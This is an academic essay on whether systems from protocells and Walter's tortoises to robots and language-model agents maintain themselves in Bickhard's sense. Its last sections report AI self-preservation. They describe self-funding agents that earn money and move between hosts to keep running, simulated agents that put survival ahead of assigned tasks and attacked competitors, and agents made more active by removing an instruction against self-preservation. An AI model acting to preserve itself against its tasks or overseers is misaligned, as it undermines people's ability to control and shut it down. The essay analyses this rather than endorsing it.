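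Deacon and colleagues call this "second-order regulation" because it controls when the basic repair process takes place. But the conditional autogen lacks the separate subsystem that Bich and colleagues require, since its sensor is the shell itself. Deacon and colleagues also say that the bound molecules give the autogen "information" about its surroundings. The conditional shell provides differentiation, whether or not "information" is the right word.

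It is less clear that the shell selects anything that helps the autogen itself last. A tougher shell in poor surroundings does help, because breaking there would be fatal. But a weaker shell in good surroundings exposes the autogen to a risk it could have avoided by staying shut. An autogen that never opened would last longest, though it would leave no copies. Deacon and colleagues describe the advantage as more successful reproduction, so it belongs mainly to the lineage, whereas Bickhard's criterion concerns the persistence of the system that does the selecting. To count the opening as self-maintenance, one would have to treat the lineage as that system, or argue that the shell is bound to break eventually and that breaking near raw material is safer.

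Deacon and colleagues call the autogen "only conceptual". Their paper includes neither a simulation nor a laboratory version, although they think chemists could probably make one because both of its component processes are well understood. They also imagine a later autogen with a DNA-like molecule that guides the order of its reactions, and acknowledge that its chemistry is largely invented. The protocell has at least been simulated on a computer, but its chemistry is also invented.

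### Three explanations of success and failure

In 2025 the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published a comparison of autopoietic, thermodynamic and autogen models of minimal normativity, meaning the least it takes for things to go well or badly for a system. Deacon and colleagues had already argued that neither the autopoietic nor the thermodynamic approach explains what holds a living system together.

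Some thermodynamic theories start from the idea that flows of energy tend to organize into patterns that use up the energy faster, as convection does in a heated liquid. Deacon and colleagues object that such a pattern hastens its own end if nothing outside renews the supply, as a flame does by burning up its candle. A living thing has to hold back some of its own processes to last, and a tendency to use energy faster can't explain how it does so.

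They object that autopoiesis describes a network of parts that produce one another but doesn't explain how the network stays together when conditions change. Putting the network in a container isn't enough, because food has to get in and waste out at suitable rates, and the container has to grow in step with its contents. If the contents double in volume and the shape stays the same, the surface has to grow by about 59%. The simulated protocell is open to this objection, because its membrane is fixed and its designers decided what could pass through.

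The protocell models have the advantage of allowing for degrees of failure. Xabier Barandiaran and Egbert argue that an account of norms must allow for reversible failures. In Egbert's 2013 model, a cell is in a "precarious" state if it will die unless its food supply changes. It is already doing badly, but it can still recover by moving. The autogen's closest equivalent is a broken shell that may or may not close again. Barandiaran and Egbert also distinguish the processes that establish a norm from the behaviour that follows it. In a protocell, the metabolism determines which states are survivable, and movement can keep the cell within them. This distinction applies much less clearly to a simple autogen, because the same reactions do both.

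### Is there a sharp step from adjusting to switching?

The protocell selects between two processes, running and tumbling. Its metabolism is a single reaction and its tendency to tumble rises smoothly with C, which can make it look like a system with one process and a variable rate. But the reasons for counting running and tumbling as two processes in *E. coli* apply here too. Running takes a hungry cell to new places, and tumbling keeps a well-fed one near its food. If a programmer replaced the link between C and tumbling with a fixed probability, the cell would still metabolize, run and tumble, but it would no longer match its movement to its needs. The protocell's control is not, however, decoupled from its metabolism.

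Egbert's combined behaviour shows why nobody will find a sharp step in the control itself. He calls it a switch, but it is a smooth S-shaped curve. A common formula for such a curve is

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*A* − *A*₀))),

where *A* is the cell's stock of metabolites and *w* is the weight given to the response to food. The response to changes in the stock gets the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, and the two are equal when *A* = *A*₀. The number *s* sets how steep the curve is. When *s* is 0, the cell always uses an equal blend of the two. When *s* is 1, *w* goes from 10% to 90% as the stock rises by about 4.4 units, and when *s* is 100, it does so within 0.044 units. The last case looks like a switch and the first plainly isn't one, but no value of *s* marks the boundary.

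A defender of the criterion can say that it depends on whether the system has different processes to choose from, and that steepness is irrelevant, just as it was for a gradual change from glucose to lactose. This reply is fair when the processes are easy to tell apart, as running and tumbling are. It is less helpful for a person who breathes faster at high altitude, which seems to be one process at two rates, even though each rate suits different conditions and the change helps the person stay alive.

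Instead of counting processes, the defender could require that no single fixed setting of the system's behaviour would let it last as well, and that some part of the system adjusts the setting to suit the conditions. The protocell passes, since a cell that hardly ever tumbled would wander away from food and one that always tumbled would never reach any. The flame fails because no part of it adjusts the burning. The conditional autogen fails if the test is applied to the individual, which would last longest with its shell fixed at its toughest.

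This version seems better, because an experimenter can answer both questions by fixing the setting and watching what happens. But it is more lenient than Bickhard's definition, since it would count faster breathing, or an enzyme that slows down as its product builds up, provided that the adjustment helps the organism survive. Bickhard already treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so he could accept these as very modest cases. Anyone who wants the criterion to pick out agents would have to say how wide a range of conditions a system must handle, or add that it must act on its surroundings.

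Even the protocell meets the criterion only with help from its programmers, who gave it a means of movement that never wears out and uses no energy. Under the model's rules, a cell that had lost all its C would keep swimming in a straight line until it reached a wall.

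## Robots that feed, recharge or rebuild themselves

The simulated protocell uses no energy to move, but a real robot does, and it stops when its energy runs out. Engineers have built robots meant to keep themselves running by finding a charger, digesting food or taking in new parts. Unlike the thermostat or the homeostat, such a robot could act in ways that help it keep acting.

A robot with an empty battery stops but doesn't fall apart, and someone can recharge it a year later and find it much as it was. A bacterium that runs out of energy eventually loses its organization, and adding sugar after that won't revive it. Whether a robot can be recursively self-maintenant therefore depends partly on whether the system is taken to be its body or its running activity.

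### Walter's tortoises

In 1949 William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, showed the press two small three-wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. He suspected that complicated behaviour might depend less on how many parts a brain has than on how richly they are connected, so he gave each tortoise only two "nerve cells", both vacuum tubes.

Holland (2003), in *The first biologically inspired robots*, uses Walter's papers and photographs to reconstruct how Walter's robots worked. A photocell above the front wheel always faces the way the wheel is pointing. One motor drives the wheel, and another steers by rotating it in one direction. Two vacuum tubes each operate a relay, and the relays control the power to the motors.

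| Situation | Relay 1 | Relay 2 | Driving motor | Steering motor | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | On | Off | Half speed | Full speed | Explores in loops |
| Moderate light | On | On | Full speed | Off | Heads for the light |
| Bright light | Off | On | Full speed | Half speed | Veers away |

A moderate light affects only relay 2, because its signal must pass through both tubes to be strong enough to move a relay. A bright light produces enough signal after one tube to open relay 1 as well. If the tortoise bumps into something, its shell closes a contact that feeds the second tube's output back into the first. The relays then flip back and forth about once a second, and the tortoise butts and turns until it is free. While this lasts, it doesn't respond to light.

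Walter put a charger and a 20-watt lamp in a hutch. The lamp is bright enough to make a fully charged tortoise turn away. As the battery runs down, the tubes amplify less, so the lamp should no longer open relay 1 and the tortoise should drive straight in. The charger then holds the tortoise still until its battery is full and releases it, and the lamp repels it again.

A weak battery directly changes the tortoise's response to light, without any part of the circuit measuring the battery, much as a shortage of C changes the protocell's movement. In this respect, the tortoise's switch depends more directly on its own needs than the receptors of *E. coli* do on the cell's.

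A drawback of this arrangement is that a tortoise with a weak battery is also worse at detecting the lamp. Suppose each tube multiplies its input, and a charged tortoise detects the lamp from 4 metres and turns away at 1 metre. Detection depends on both tubes and turning away on only one, and brightness falls with the square of the distance. If each tube's amplification drops by half, the tortoise gets to within about 0.7 metres before turning away, but it detects the lamp only from 2 metres.

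Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Walter expected that most tortoises, if left alone, would "perish by the wayside" with flat batteries. The lamp set fire to the first hutch, and nobody fitted a charger to its replacement. According to *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015), a web page on the circuits, neither a restored tortoise nor modern replicas have shown the low-battery effect, though fine adjustment might produce it. The page also reproduces a 1951 article that instead explains the effect by a battery too weak to power the steering motor, so that the tortoise fails to turn away. Walter's photographs show tortoises entering the hutch, which is evidence that they were attracted to light but not that they recharged.

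Even if the recharge cycle had worked, leaving the hutch would not have helped keep a tortoise running. If Walter had fixed the amplification at the low setting, a tortoise would probably have returned to the charger whenever it was released, and run for longer. The tortoise's other changes in behaviour are better examples of selection among self-maintaining processes. In a dark room, it has to explore to find the lamp. Once it detects the lamp, it has to stop exploring and head for it, and if a chair blocks the way, it has to stop responding to the lamp until it gets free. None of these behaviours would be enough alone in a cluttered room, and light and touch select the one that suits the situation.

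### A robot that runs on flies

The EcoBots, another series of robots from Bristol, get their electricity from food. They use microbial fuel cells, which are containers of bacteria with an electrode inside. The bacteria break down food, and the electrode collects some of the electrons this releases. The electrons power the robot as they flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with protons and oxygen to form water.

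Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues, in *Artificial symbiosis*, describe EcoBot-II, a robot powered by fuel cells containing bacteria from sewage sludge. The researchers first left the bacteria unfed for about a day, so that leftover nutrients wouldn't power the robot, then put one fly in each fuel cell. In short trials, the robot stored energy for about 14 minutes, rolled two or three centimetres towards a lamp, then stopped to recharge. It also measured the temperature and sent the reading by radio. It took six hours to travel half a metre.

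In longer trials, EcoBot-II ran for an average of 11 days on a single feeding and covered about 2 metres. The longest run lasted 12 days. The researchers supplied the flies and moistened the outer electrodes by hand once a day for the first five days. They suggest that a later robot could catch its own flies with a scented trap, which would use no electricity.

EcoBot-II's movement toward the lamp didn't help feed it, because there was no food there. Waiting let charge build up, but it was the only process the robot had that contributed to its energy supply. Its circuit switched between storing energy and using it, so it didn't select among ways of maintaining itself.

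EcoBot-III came closer to feeding itself. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues designed it to collect food and water, digest the food and get rid of the waste (*EcoBot-III*, 2010). It ran for seven days on sludge before a mechanical failure required someone to step in. A review, *Microbial fuel cells*, calls it the first self-sustainable robot because it completed the cycle from taking in food to expelling waste. That seems too generous if "self-sustainable" includes repair, since the robot couldn't mend the machinery that processed its fuel.

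*Artificial symbiosis in EcoBots* defines energetic autonomy as remaining viable for long periods without crossing any "lethal limits". Running out of energy is lethal for the bacteria in EcoBot's fuel cells, though not for its motors and plastic frame, and the EcoBot team was careful not to starve the bacteria to death when running the cells down. Each bacterium maintains itself, but it did so before anyone put it in a robot. If the robot caught the bacteria's food and they powered the catching, the two would depend on each other, and together they would have a much better claim to self-maintenance than the robot alone.

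### Robots that take in other robots' parts

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2024) tried to make robots that could grow and repair their own bodies. Their building block, the Truss Link, is a motorized bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres and has a magnet at each end. One link can only crawl forwards and backwards, but several can join into shapes that move in other ways. To count as robot metabolism, growth must use only the robot's own abilities, or help from robots made of the same parts. The only supplies allowed are energy and more robot parts.

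In the main demonstration, six separate links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These joined into a flat shape that crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which helped it move down a slope about two-thirds faster.

The researchers made 37 folding attempts while they adjusted the surroundings and an operator learned to control the robot. After their final adjustment, they got the first tetrahedron on the sixth attempt. In another experiment, a finished robot lifted flat links from above so that they could close into a tetrahedron. The researchers needed 61 trials to find a suitable arrangement, which then worked three times in ten.

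The repair trials are more relevant to self-maintenance. Robots crawled off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart on landing. Wyder and colleagues show one successful reassembly for each of three shapes, but report several failures and give no overall success rate. They also had a tetrahedral robot replace the link it used as a walking stick. The robot latched on to a new link, the old link detached and rolled down the slope, and the robot toppled over twice so that it could pick up the new one.

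A person operated the robots in all of these physical experiments, sending commands or starting prepared sequences of movements from a keyboard. The operator saw which link was loose and decided what to do. Wyder and colleagues list sensors and automatic control as future work.

Wyder and colleagues also tested which shapes links would form without an operator, by simulating 2,000 runs in which links received random commands for 20 minutes. The flat six-link shape appeared in 44.3% of runs, helped by starting positions that the researchers chose to match the physical experiment. No tetrahedron formed. They infer from the operator's success that more runs would have produced one, and that links could therefore "grow" even by acting at random. The operator's success shows at most that a tetrahedron is possible, and random growth would still not be recursive self-maintenance.

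Each link can respond to a low battery without an operator. The researchers programmed it to contract and withdraw its magnets when its charge gets too low, so that a larger robot can shed it. They compare this to the programmed death of cells in an animal. They don't discuss what this means for a Truss Link robot left alone, but if the routine works as described, its links will detach from one another as their batteries run down.

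### Is the system the body or the activity?

If the system is the robot's body, a tortoise fails the first of the five questions because its body has energy-well stability. Its activity doesn't help it last either, since moving wears out the gears and risks a fall down the stairs. Two tortoises from a batch made in 1951 survive in museums, where they have lasted much better than if they had kept exploring. A robot that avoids stairs is protecting itself from an accident, as an autopilot does.

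The Truss Link robot is an exception if we count the arrangement of its links as its body, because that arrangement lasts only as long as the batteries. Taking in charged links could maintain the arrangement even as every original link was replaced, much as a flame persists while its atoms change. But the arrangement depends on energy only because the robot is programmed to shed links. The magnets are permanent and would hold without power, so an engineer could remove the dependence by deleting the shedding routine.

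The five questions have more interesting answers if the system is the running activity. In all three machines, this activity is far from equilibrium, because the currents and movements stop without energy.

| Question | Tortoise | EcoBot-II | Truss Link robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it cease if isolated? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does its activity help it persist? | By design, but no record shows a full recharge | Barely, since people feed it | Yes, when it takes in charged links |
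| Has it several such processes? | Exploring, approaching light and getting free | No | Reassembly and replacing links |
| Does it select among them? | Yes, by light and touch | No | An operator does |
| What about the switching machinery? | Durable, and built by people | It has no such switch | The operator does most of the switching |

A tortoise with a working charger would therefore meet Bickhard's definition, and so would a robot vacuum cleaner that searches for its dock, drives to it and frees itself from chair legs on the way. But the vacuum cleaner's activity does not build or maintain its switches, so it would qualify only under the weaker version of the fifth question, and Bich and colleagues would exclude it.

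A robot's running activity is still a candidate for the system that maintains itself, even though the robot can stop and start again with nothing lost. A candle flame can also be relit after it goes out, with most of the candle left, and Bickhard counts the flame as the system, not the candle. It would be inconsistent to count the flame but then count the robot's body instead of its activity just because the body survives.

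The ability to restart doesn't separate machines from living things either. Laboratories freeze bacteria for years and revive them by thawing. While frozen, a bacterium does no work to maintain itself, and its stability is more like a rock's. At ordinary working temperatures, however, an inactive cell decays while an inactive robot mostly doesn't, because a cell's activity rebuilds the parts that carry it out. This is a good reason to rank a cell's autonomy far above a vacuum cleaner's, but it depends on the upkeep of parts, which Bickhard's definition leaves optional.

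### Bickhard on machines

Bickhard argued in 1993 that a pattern of bits in a computer can stand for a dog only because a designer or user has decided that it does. The computer has no access to that decision, so the pattern represents nothing for the computer itself. He made the same argument about sensor states that merely correspond to something in the world.

He instead proposed a control structure in which a system with a goal interacts with its surroundings and ends up in internal state A or B. State A leads it to try one strategy, and state B another. The selection can be wrong, as a bacterium's swimming can, but here the failure is an internal condition, so the system can respond by trying something else.

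This structure does not require living tissue. Bickhard presented his theory as a framework for building machines with genuine representation, and *Levels of Representationality* describes a framework for cognition "whether natural or artificial". In the 1990s he also argued that moderately complex robots naturally have a form of representation of their own.

The tortoise has part of this structure. When an obstacle blocks its approach, the contact in its shell detects this and changes what the tortoise does. But the tortoise can't detect that a light is the wrong one. Holland quotes a document from Walter's institute that describes a tortoise circling between two candles until something else attracts it or it "perishes for want of nourishment". The tortoise is then like *E. coli* swimming towards a chemical that doesn't feed it.

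Bickhard's more recent remarks about robots put more weight on thermodynamics. Emerj, a technology site, reports his view that a robot able to plug itself in is further from equilibrium than other machines, but that almost every part of it is "like the rock". Singularity Weblog's *Dr. Mark Bickhard* suggests in its summary of his views that no physical form could give a robot norms of its own, but his quoted words are about robots "as we currently conceive them". This narrower claim fits better with his earlier writing and with *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, which interprets his account as concerned with physical systems generally, in contrast to Hubert Dreyfus's, which is framed in terms of human bodies.

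The comparison with a rock doesn't settle the question, because almost every part of a candle is like a rock too. Bickhard could answer that autonomy comes in degrees, and that a self-charging robot has little of it because so little of the robot depends on its own activity. That seems right, but it still gives the robot a low place on his scale, and the robot's ability to select between activities would put it above the candle flame.

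### Building robots with more to lose

If too little of a robot depends on its activity, one remedy is to make more of it do so. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers give robots soft, vulnerable bodies, so that each robot would have its own condition to look after. This helps with part of the problem, since a robot that tears easily has a reason, at least from an observer's point of view, to move carefully. But fragile things don't necessarily need upkeep; a wine glass, for example, can stand in a cupboard for a century without doing anything.

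A robot's body would need upkeep if its parts wore out even when nothing hit them and the robot had to replace them. If each link lasted 30 days, a Truss Link robot of seven links would have to find a new one about every four days on average, and a robot of 70 links would need more than two a day. A robot that fell behind for long would lose its shape and with it the ability to collect links. Its body would be far from equilibrium, and recharging the battery would not be enough to maintain it. If the robot also detected which links were failing and selected a suitable repair without an operator, it would be a much stronger candidate than any of the three machines.

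Di Paolo asks for robots whose way of behaving is itself precarious, meaning that it lasts only as long as the robot's own activity sustains it. A robot might, for example, have a habit of steering by the left-hand wall that fades unless the robot keeps using it successfully. Recharging the robot wouldn't restore a lost habit. A tortoise's way of behaving is never at risk like this, because it is in the wiring, which stays the same when the battery is flat. The advantage of Di Paolo's proposal is that a robot that stops loses something real, even if its body doesn't decay. Its weakness is that the robot would be maintaining a habit, which can persist even when it harms the robot.

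*The Enactive Approach* (Di Paolo and Thompson, 2012) adopts a definition of autonomy that also includes precariousness. It defines an autonomous system as a network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down without the rest. Mario Villalobos and Joe Dewhurst argue that a computational system can meet the enactive definition, though many enactivists have assumed that a computer can't be autonomous. Their example is a physical Turing machine, a simple computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The head changes the tape, and the tape changes what the head does, so the machine's operations form a closed loop.

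A closed loop is a weak requirement, since a thermostat and a heated room form one too. Villalobos and Dewhurst therefore also consider precariousness, and suggest that someone could design a precarious Turing machine. This seems possible in principle, because if the machine's computations controlled the power supply to its own head, a bad enough computation would end the process. The machine would still have to do more to satisfy Bickhard's definition, but that definition concerns what the computations do for the machine and doesn't rule it out for being computational.

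## Language-model agents: what, if anything, is maintaining itself

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that engineers set by training it on a large body of writing. By itself, the model keeps no record of what it has done. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as a language model placed in a persistent loop. Software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, and treats some of the model's output as commands to do things such as search the web or run a program. The software then adds the results to the model's input and calls it again. Stored notes carry information from one call to the next.

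People now run such agents for days or weeks at a time. Whether any of them maintains itself depends on which part of this arrangement counts as the system.

### Four candidates for the system

The stored weights are the easiest candidate to rule out. They are a file, which lasts even when the disk is unplugged. Using the model doesn't change the file, so the model's ordinary activity neither maintains it nor wears it out.

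The running computation stops as soon as the power goes off. It supplies part of its own input, since each word the model produces is used to produce the next, but this does not keep the power on. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, observe that the hardware's operations do not depend on what processing is taking place, or on whether any is. The computation also tends to end itself, because the model produces a stop marker when it has completed its answer.

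The loop with its stored notes lasts longer, and it is what most people mean by an agent. But a programming agent normally stops when it has finished the program, so working better makes it stop sooner. Some loops have no final task. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) ran six agents for about twelve weeks. Each agent woke on a schedule, read files describing its policies and identity, and could rewrite them for its next waking. This preserved something like a character over time. But rewriting the files did not provide the scheduler or the money for model calls that the next waking depended on.

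The last candidate is the whole arrangement, including the data centres and the staff who run them. It needs constant upkeep, which the model's work helps pay for. The staff can repair servers, look for new customers or train a better model, depending on what has gone wrong.

| Question | Stored weights | Running computation | Loop with memory | Whole arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would it cease if isolated? | No | Yes | Its activity would, but its files would remain | Yes |
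| Does its activity help it persist? | It has none | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Has it several such processes? | No | No | Not usually | Yes |
| Does it select among them? | No | No | It selects actions, but rarely for this purpose | Yes, mostly through its staff |
| What about the switching machinery? | It has none of its own | Durable, and maintained by people | Durable, and maintained by people | The staff, who are part of the whole, maintain it |

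The whole arrangement passes all five questions, but it is a company, and it would pass them with a different model or none. In Bickhard's terms, the model may serve a function for the company, as a heart does for a body, but that makes neither the model nor the heart an agent. The loop is the best candidate for a language-model agent that qualifies in its own right, but it would have to do something most loops don't.

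### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros test ChatGPT against three conditions for agency that Barandiaran had set out with Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde in 2009. The first, individuality, requires that an agent produce, or at least sustain, itself as something distinct from its surroundings. The second, normativity, requires that this process make some things good for the agent and others bad. The third, interactional asymmetry, requires that the agent be the source of its dealings with its surroundings and regulate them by its own norms. A nurse's care, for example, may be just what a hospital patient needs, but it doesn't meet the third condition because it isn't something the patient does.

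Their standard example of a system that meets the conditions is a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient. They conclude that ChatGPT fails the first condition because people build and maintain it. It fails the second because its designers chose the target that training pushes it towards, and missing that target doesn't threaten its existence. They are less severe on the third condition. A prompt starts the model's activity, but its output also feeds back into its input, and the memory, planning and tools that turn a model into an agent give it more of the initiative.

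Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" or "library-that-talks". An automaton, in their sense, carries out complicated operations without supervision but doesn't define its own norms. ChatGPT can hold a conversation and mediates between its users and the huge body of writing it learned from. Its output has the structure of purposeful behaviour because people wrote those texts for purposes, and further training keeps it within bounds that people find acceptable. They don't mean these terms as a dismissal, and think that writing language models off as mere statistics leads people to underestimate their effects.

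They revised the paper in 2025 to cover newer systems, including models that reason at length before answering, and kept their conclusion. They thought it was too early to say whether agents built on these models could even operate as if they were genuine agents. More evidence is now available. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which agents, with little human guidance, wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions).

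Work on this scale weakens the objection about asymmetry, because a short instruction explains very little of what the agents then do. It also weakens one of the paper's examples, that a model never realizes its mistake unless someone prompts it. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and try again without anyone prompting it. But the other two conditions concern what keeps the system going and where its norms come from. A compiler project can run for weeks without changing either, if someone else pays for the computing and decided to have a compiler built.

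### The case against algorithms

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) make the more sweeping claim that no algorithm could be an agent. They say an algorithm works in a "small world", where a programmer has already settled what kinds of thing there are and what counts as a solution. An organism lives in a "large world", where indefinitely many features might matter, so it has to pick out what is relevant to it before it can solve a problem. For example, a paramecium and a porpoise both swim in water, but the paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it and it has to drill its way through, while the porpoise has to deal with how water flows around a large body.

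Jaeger and colleagues argue that this step can't be wholly algorithmic. An algorithm that searches for the right features to consider needs limits on its search, but finding the right limits is another search problem, and so on without end. Rules of thumb shorten a search, but using one requires recognizing that it suits the present situation. No one could list the relevant features of all situations in advance, because those features have no property in common.

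Jaeger and colleagues argue that only organisms are true agents. In their view, organisms can do what algorithms can't because organisms have goals of their own. An organism has to keep manufacturing itself or die, so whatever helps or hinders this is relevant to it. Machines have only the purposes that people give them.

The argument about computation seems weaker than the one about upkeep. It may show that no algorithm can find what is relevant in every situation, but no organism can do that either. *E. coli* inherits a few kinds of receptor, which can lead it towards chemicals that don't feed it. If an inherited, fallible sense of what matters is enough for a bacterium, we need a further reason why a learned, fallible one isn't enough for a program. Foster emphasizes that current agents can work out what to do with tools and surroundings that nobody fully modelled beforehand.

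Jaeger and colleagues would reply that the training still supplies the frame from outside, if indirectly, and that a program can only mimic the ability to find what is relevant. The first part is awkward for them because *E. coli* didn't choose its receptors either. The second part makes their claim hard to test, because if every success by a program counts as mimicry, nothing a program does could be evidence against the claim.

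The argument about upkeep sets a stricter standard than Bickhard's, because it requires a system to manufacture itself. A language-model agent, like a robot vacuum cleaner, fails this standard because it doesn't manufacture itself. The argument doesn't depend on what algorithms can compute, so the agent would fail even if its parts did something that no algorithm could do.

### Definitions that ignore upkeep

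Engineers usually define agents by what they can do. Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, say that a system has "functional agency" if it can do three things:

1. generate actions towards an objective, using information from its environment,
2. represent how actions are related to outcomes, and
3. adapt its behaviour when those relations change, so that it still does well by the objective.

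Each ability comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts to the temperature but has no model of outcomes and can't adapt, so it has no functional agency. A language model responds to the whole conversation so far, has learned which responses tend to follow which prompts, and adapts to the context without changing its weights. A self-driving car has a better model of outcomes because it represents what steering and braking will do. People can also imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

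Miehling and colleagues cite Barandiaran and Almendros but explicitly set aside their stronger condition, that an agent must have autonomy over its ends. Functional agency, as Miehling and colleagues define it, requires only autonomy over means, and someone else may have specified the goal. The two groups can therefore agree on nearly every fact about a language model and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

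Foster's definition is similar, though it puts more weight on duration. An agentic system persists, decides when to act, pursues goals and works in an environment that nobody has fully specified. He contrasts this with a process, the unit an operating system uses to manage a running program: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". The concept of a process doesn't include any value in its continuing to run, so its termination is only an event. Foster wants computer scientists to connect an agent's use of resources to the worth of its goal. Even then, continuing to run would matter for the sake of the goal.

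These definitions are better than Bickhard's for many practical purposes. Someone who gives an agent access to a company's files needs to know what it can bring about and how it will respond to obstacles, and learning that it doesn't maintain itself would be little help. The definitions also classify some cases in the opposite way from Bickhard's. On a strict reading, *E. coli* would fail the second of the three conditions because nothing in its chemotaxis pathway holds an expectation of food, whereas a language model meets that condition to some degree.

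### Goals and operating conditions

*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) comes closer to the biological tradition. It proposes a general design for artificial agents that separates an agent's goals from its operating conditions, which are the internal states it must maintain to pursue any goal. For a self-driving car, the goals include reaching the destination and avoiding collisions, and the operating conditions include a charged battery, working brakes and sound software.

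Sifakis lists four kinds of conditions. Survival conditions cover resources such as energy, memory and computing power. Safety and security conditions cover faults and attacks. Self-fulfilment conditions concern the agent's ability to keep learning, so a car with an outdated map fails one of them even though it still drives. Social recognition conditions concern whether others will work with the agent. His example is a factory robot whose faulty sensor causes it to deliver several packages to the wrong places, after which the other machines and the staff stop relying on it.

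A separate "proactive" module monitors these conditions. When one fails, the module lists goals that might restore it, removes any that are impossible or forbidden, and selects the most useful of the rest. A car with a low battery might recharge at station A, recharge at station B or have the battery replaced. The distrusted robot might ask for a check of its sensors, offer to make test deliveries or ask a person to verify its work.

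This is very close to recursive self-maintenance. The module differentiates conditions and selects among several ways of keeping the agent going. It is also separate from the processes it controls, as Bich and colleagues require of regulation, though the agent doesn't produce the module. The main difference is that the agent maintains itself to fulfil a mission, whereas a bacterium has no mission for which its survival is only a means. Sifakis defines operating conditions as those the agent needs to fulfil its mission, so the battery matters because the agent needs it for the journey.

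The line between goals and operating conditions is not always clear. Sifakis counts a sufficient battery charge as an operating condition but lists charging the battery to 80% as a goal, along with always keeping a positive bank balance. For a program that has to pay for its own computing, a positive balance would be an operating condition too.

### A program that pays for its own hosting

Suppose a program on a rented server uses a language model to decide what to do. It looks for paid work when its funds run low and moves to another host when its server fails. Qu and colleagues call a more capable version of this program a self-sovereign agent. Their definition requires a system to act without supervision, acquire and spend the resources it needs, survive the loss of any one host, and adapt its methods as circumstances change.

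Suppose the program's server and model calls cost $10 a day, and it starts looking for work when its balance falls to $100. Without any income, it will stop in ten days. If it earns $15 a day, its balance grows by $5 a day. If it earns only $8, it loses $2 a day and stops after 50 days. Qu and colleagues say that an agent can fund itself when its expected revenue at least covers its costs, including the cost of failed attempts. But a program that earns enough on average could still run out of money, because two weeks without work would cost $140, more than the $100 it has in reserve.

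The program's running activity is far from equilibrium, and earning money and moving to a new server both help it continue. Neither process can replace the other, because more money won't restore a failed server and a new server at the same price won't refill an empty account. The program also distinguishes the two conditions and selects the process that suits each. It therefore meets Bickhard's definition, provided that its switching machinery lasts. This excludes a design in which the part that detects a failed server runs only on that server, because that part would fail along with it.

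The program could satisfy only the weaker version of the fifth question. Programmers wrote the switch, and the program does nothing to repair the machines that run it. If another company operates the language model, that company's computers carry out each selection. Bich and colleagues would not count this as regulation by the program.

Such a program is still largely hypothetical. Qu and colleagues find little evidence that agents can support themselves for long. Small errors build up over long tasks, attempts at self-improvement can damage existing abilities, and researchers lack good tests that measure an agent's earnings and costs together.

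The six OpenLife agents are the nearest real case of self-maintenance. Masumori and colleagues deducted the cost of each model call from an agent's budget and treated an empty budget as death. The agents started with a balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before it ran out. The researchers then gave them an allowance of $15 a day. On day 85, a stranger paid $5, a third of one day's allowance, for a book of essays that one agent had written and published. This was the first income any of them earned outside an assigned task.

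People also set up the agents' accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents requested. Some of the difficulty was external, because websites that require a phone number or proof of being human exclude the agents from many ways of earning money. But Masumori and colleagues also report that a model that is good at solving the problems it is given is much worse at finding the problems it must solve to persist. They take this as a sign that autonomy is harder than automation.

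### Depending on people and depending on plants

Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that relying on machines and code it didn't make doesn't rule out a language model being alive, because all living things rely on others. People need amino acids that their bodies can't produce, sexual reproduction requires a mate, and a virus relies on its host for its entire metabolism.

The argument applies equally well to self-maintenance, which never required independence. It also matters little that the program's helpers are people who could decide to stop. A dairy cow maintains herself even though she lives on feed that a farmer provides in return for milk, and the farmer may sell her for slaughter if she stops producing it.

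But the cow depends on the farmer for hay, which her own body turns into muscle, enzymes and new gut lining. The program pays other people to provide electricity, replace disks and repair cooling systems. Both secure their supplies, but only the cow rebuilds herself. This is a difference of degree, because bacteria in the cow's gut do much of her digesting, and a program could conceivably hire and direct its own technicians. At present, however, the difference is large, and it corresponds to the gap between the weaker and stronger versions of the fifth question.

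Hintze's virus has as little to do with its own upkeep as the program does, but it is doubtful support for calling the program an agent. Hintze asks whether language models could be alive in the sense of reproducing and evolving, and a virus does both. Outside a host, though, a virus particle is like a closed autogen and does nothing to keep itself in existence. A virus can therefore count as alive on that definition and still be a poor example of an agent. Researchers also test whether models can replicate themselves. Hintze reports that five of nine leading models wrote code for a small language model whose offspring could reproduce in turn, although it remains infeasible for a large model to reproduce by teaching a successor.

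### Acting to stay in operation

Imagine two copies of the self-funding program. One has a real bank account, and its host will shut it down if it can't pay. The other has a simulated account in a researcher's test, and the researcher's university pays for the server whatever the balance is. If neither program can tell which account it has, both will look for work when the balance falls, and a transcript of their decisions could be identical. But only the first program's work helps keep it running.

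A system can act to stay in operation without maintaining itself. Masumori and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which language-model agents facing scarcity sometimes put their survival ahead of their assigned tasks, and even attacked competitors. The resources they fought over existed only in the simulation, so winning them did nothing to keep the models running.

Such behaviour may also depend heavily on what people tell the model. The software behind OpenLife originally came with an instruction that the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. About a month into the run, the researchers removed this instruction and described the agent as artificial life. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Because they made other changes during the run, they say they can't cleanly separate what emerged by itself from the effect of the new description. A different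 prompt might reverse the behaviour, but it wouldn't change whether the agent's computing had to be paid for.

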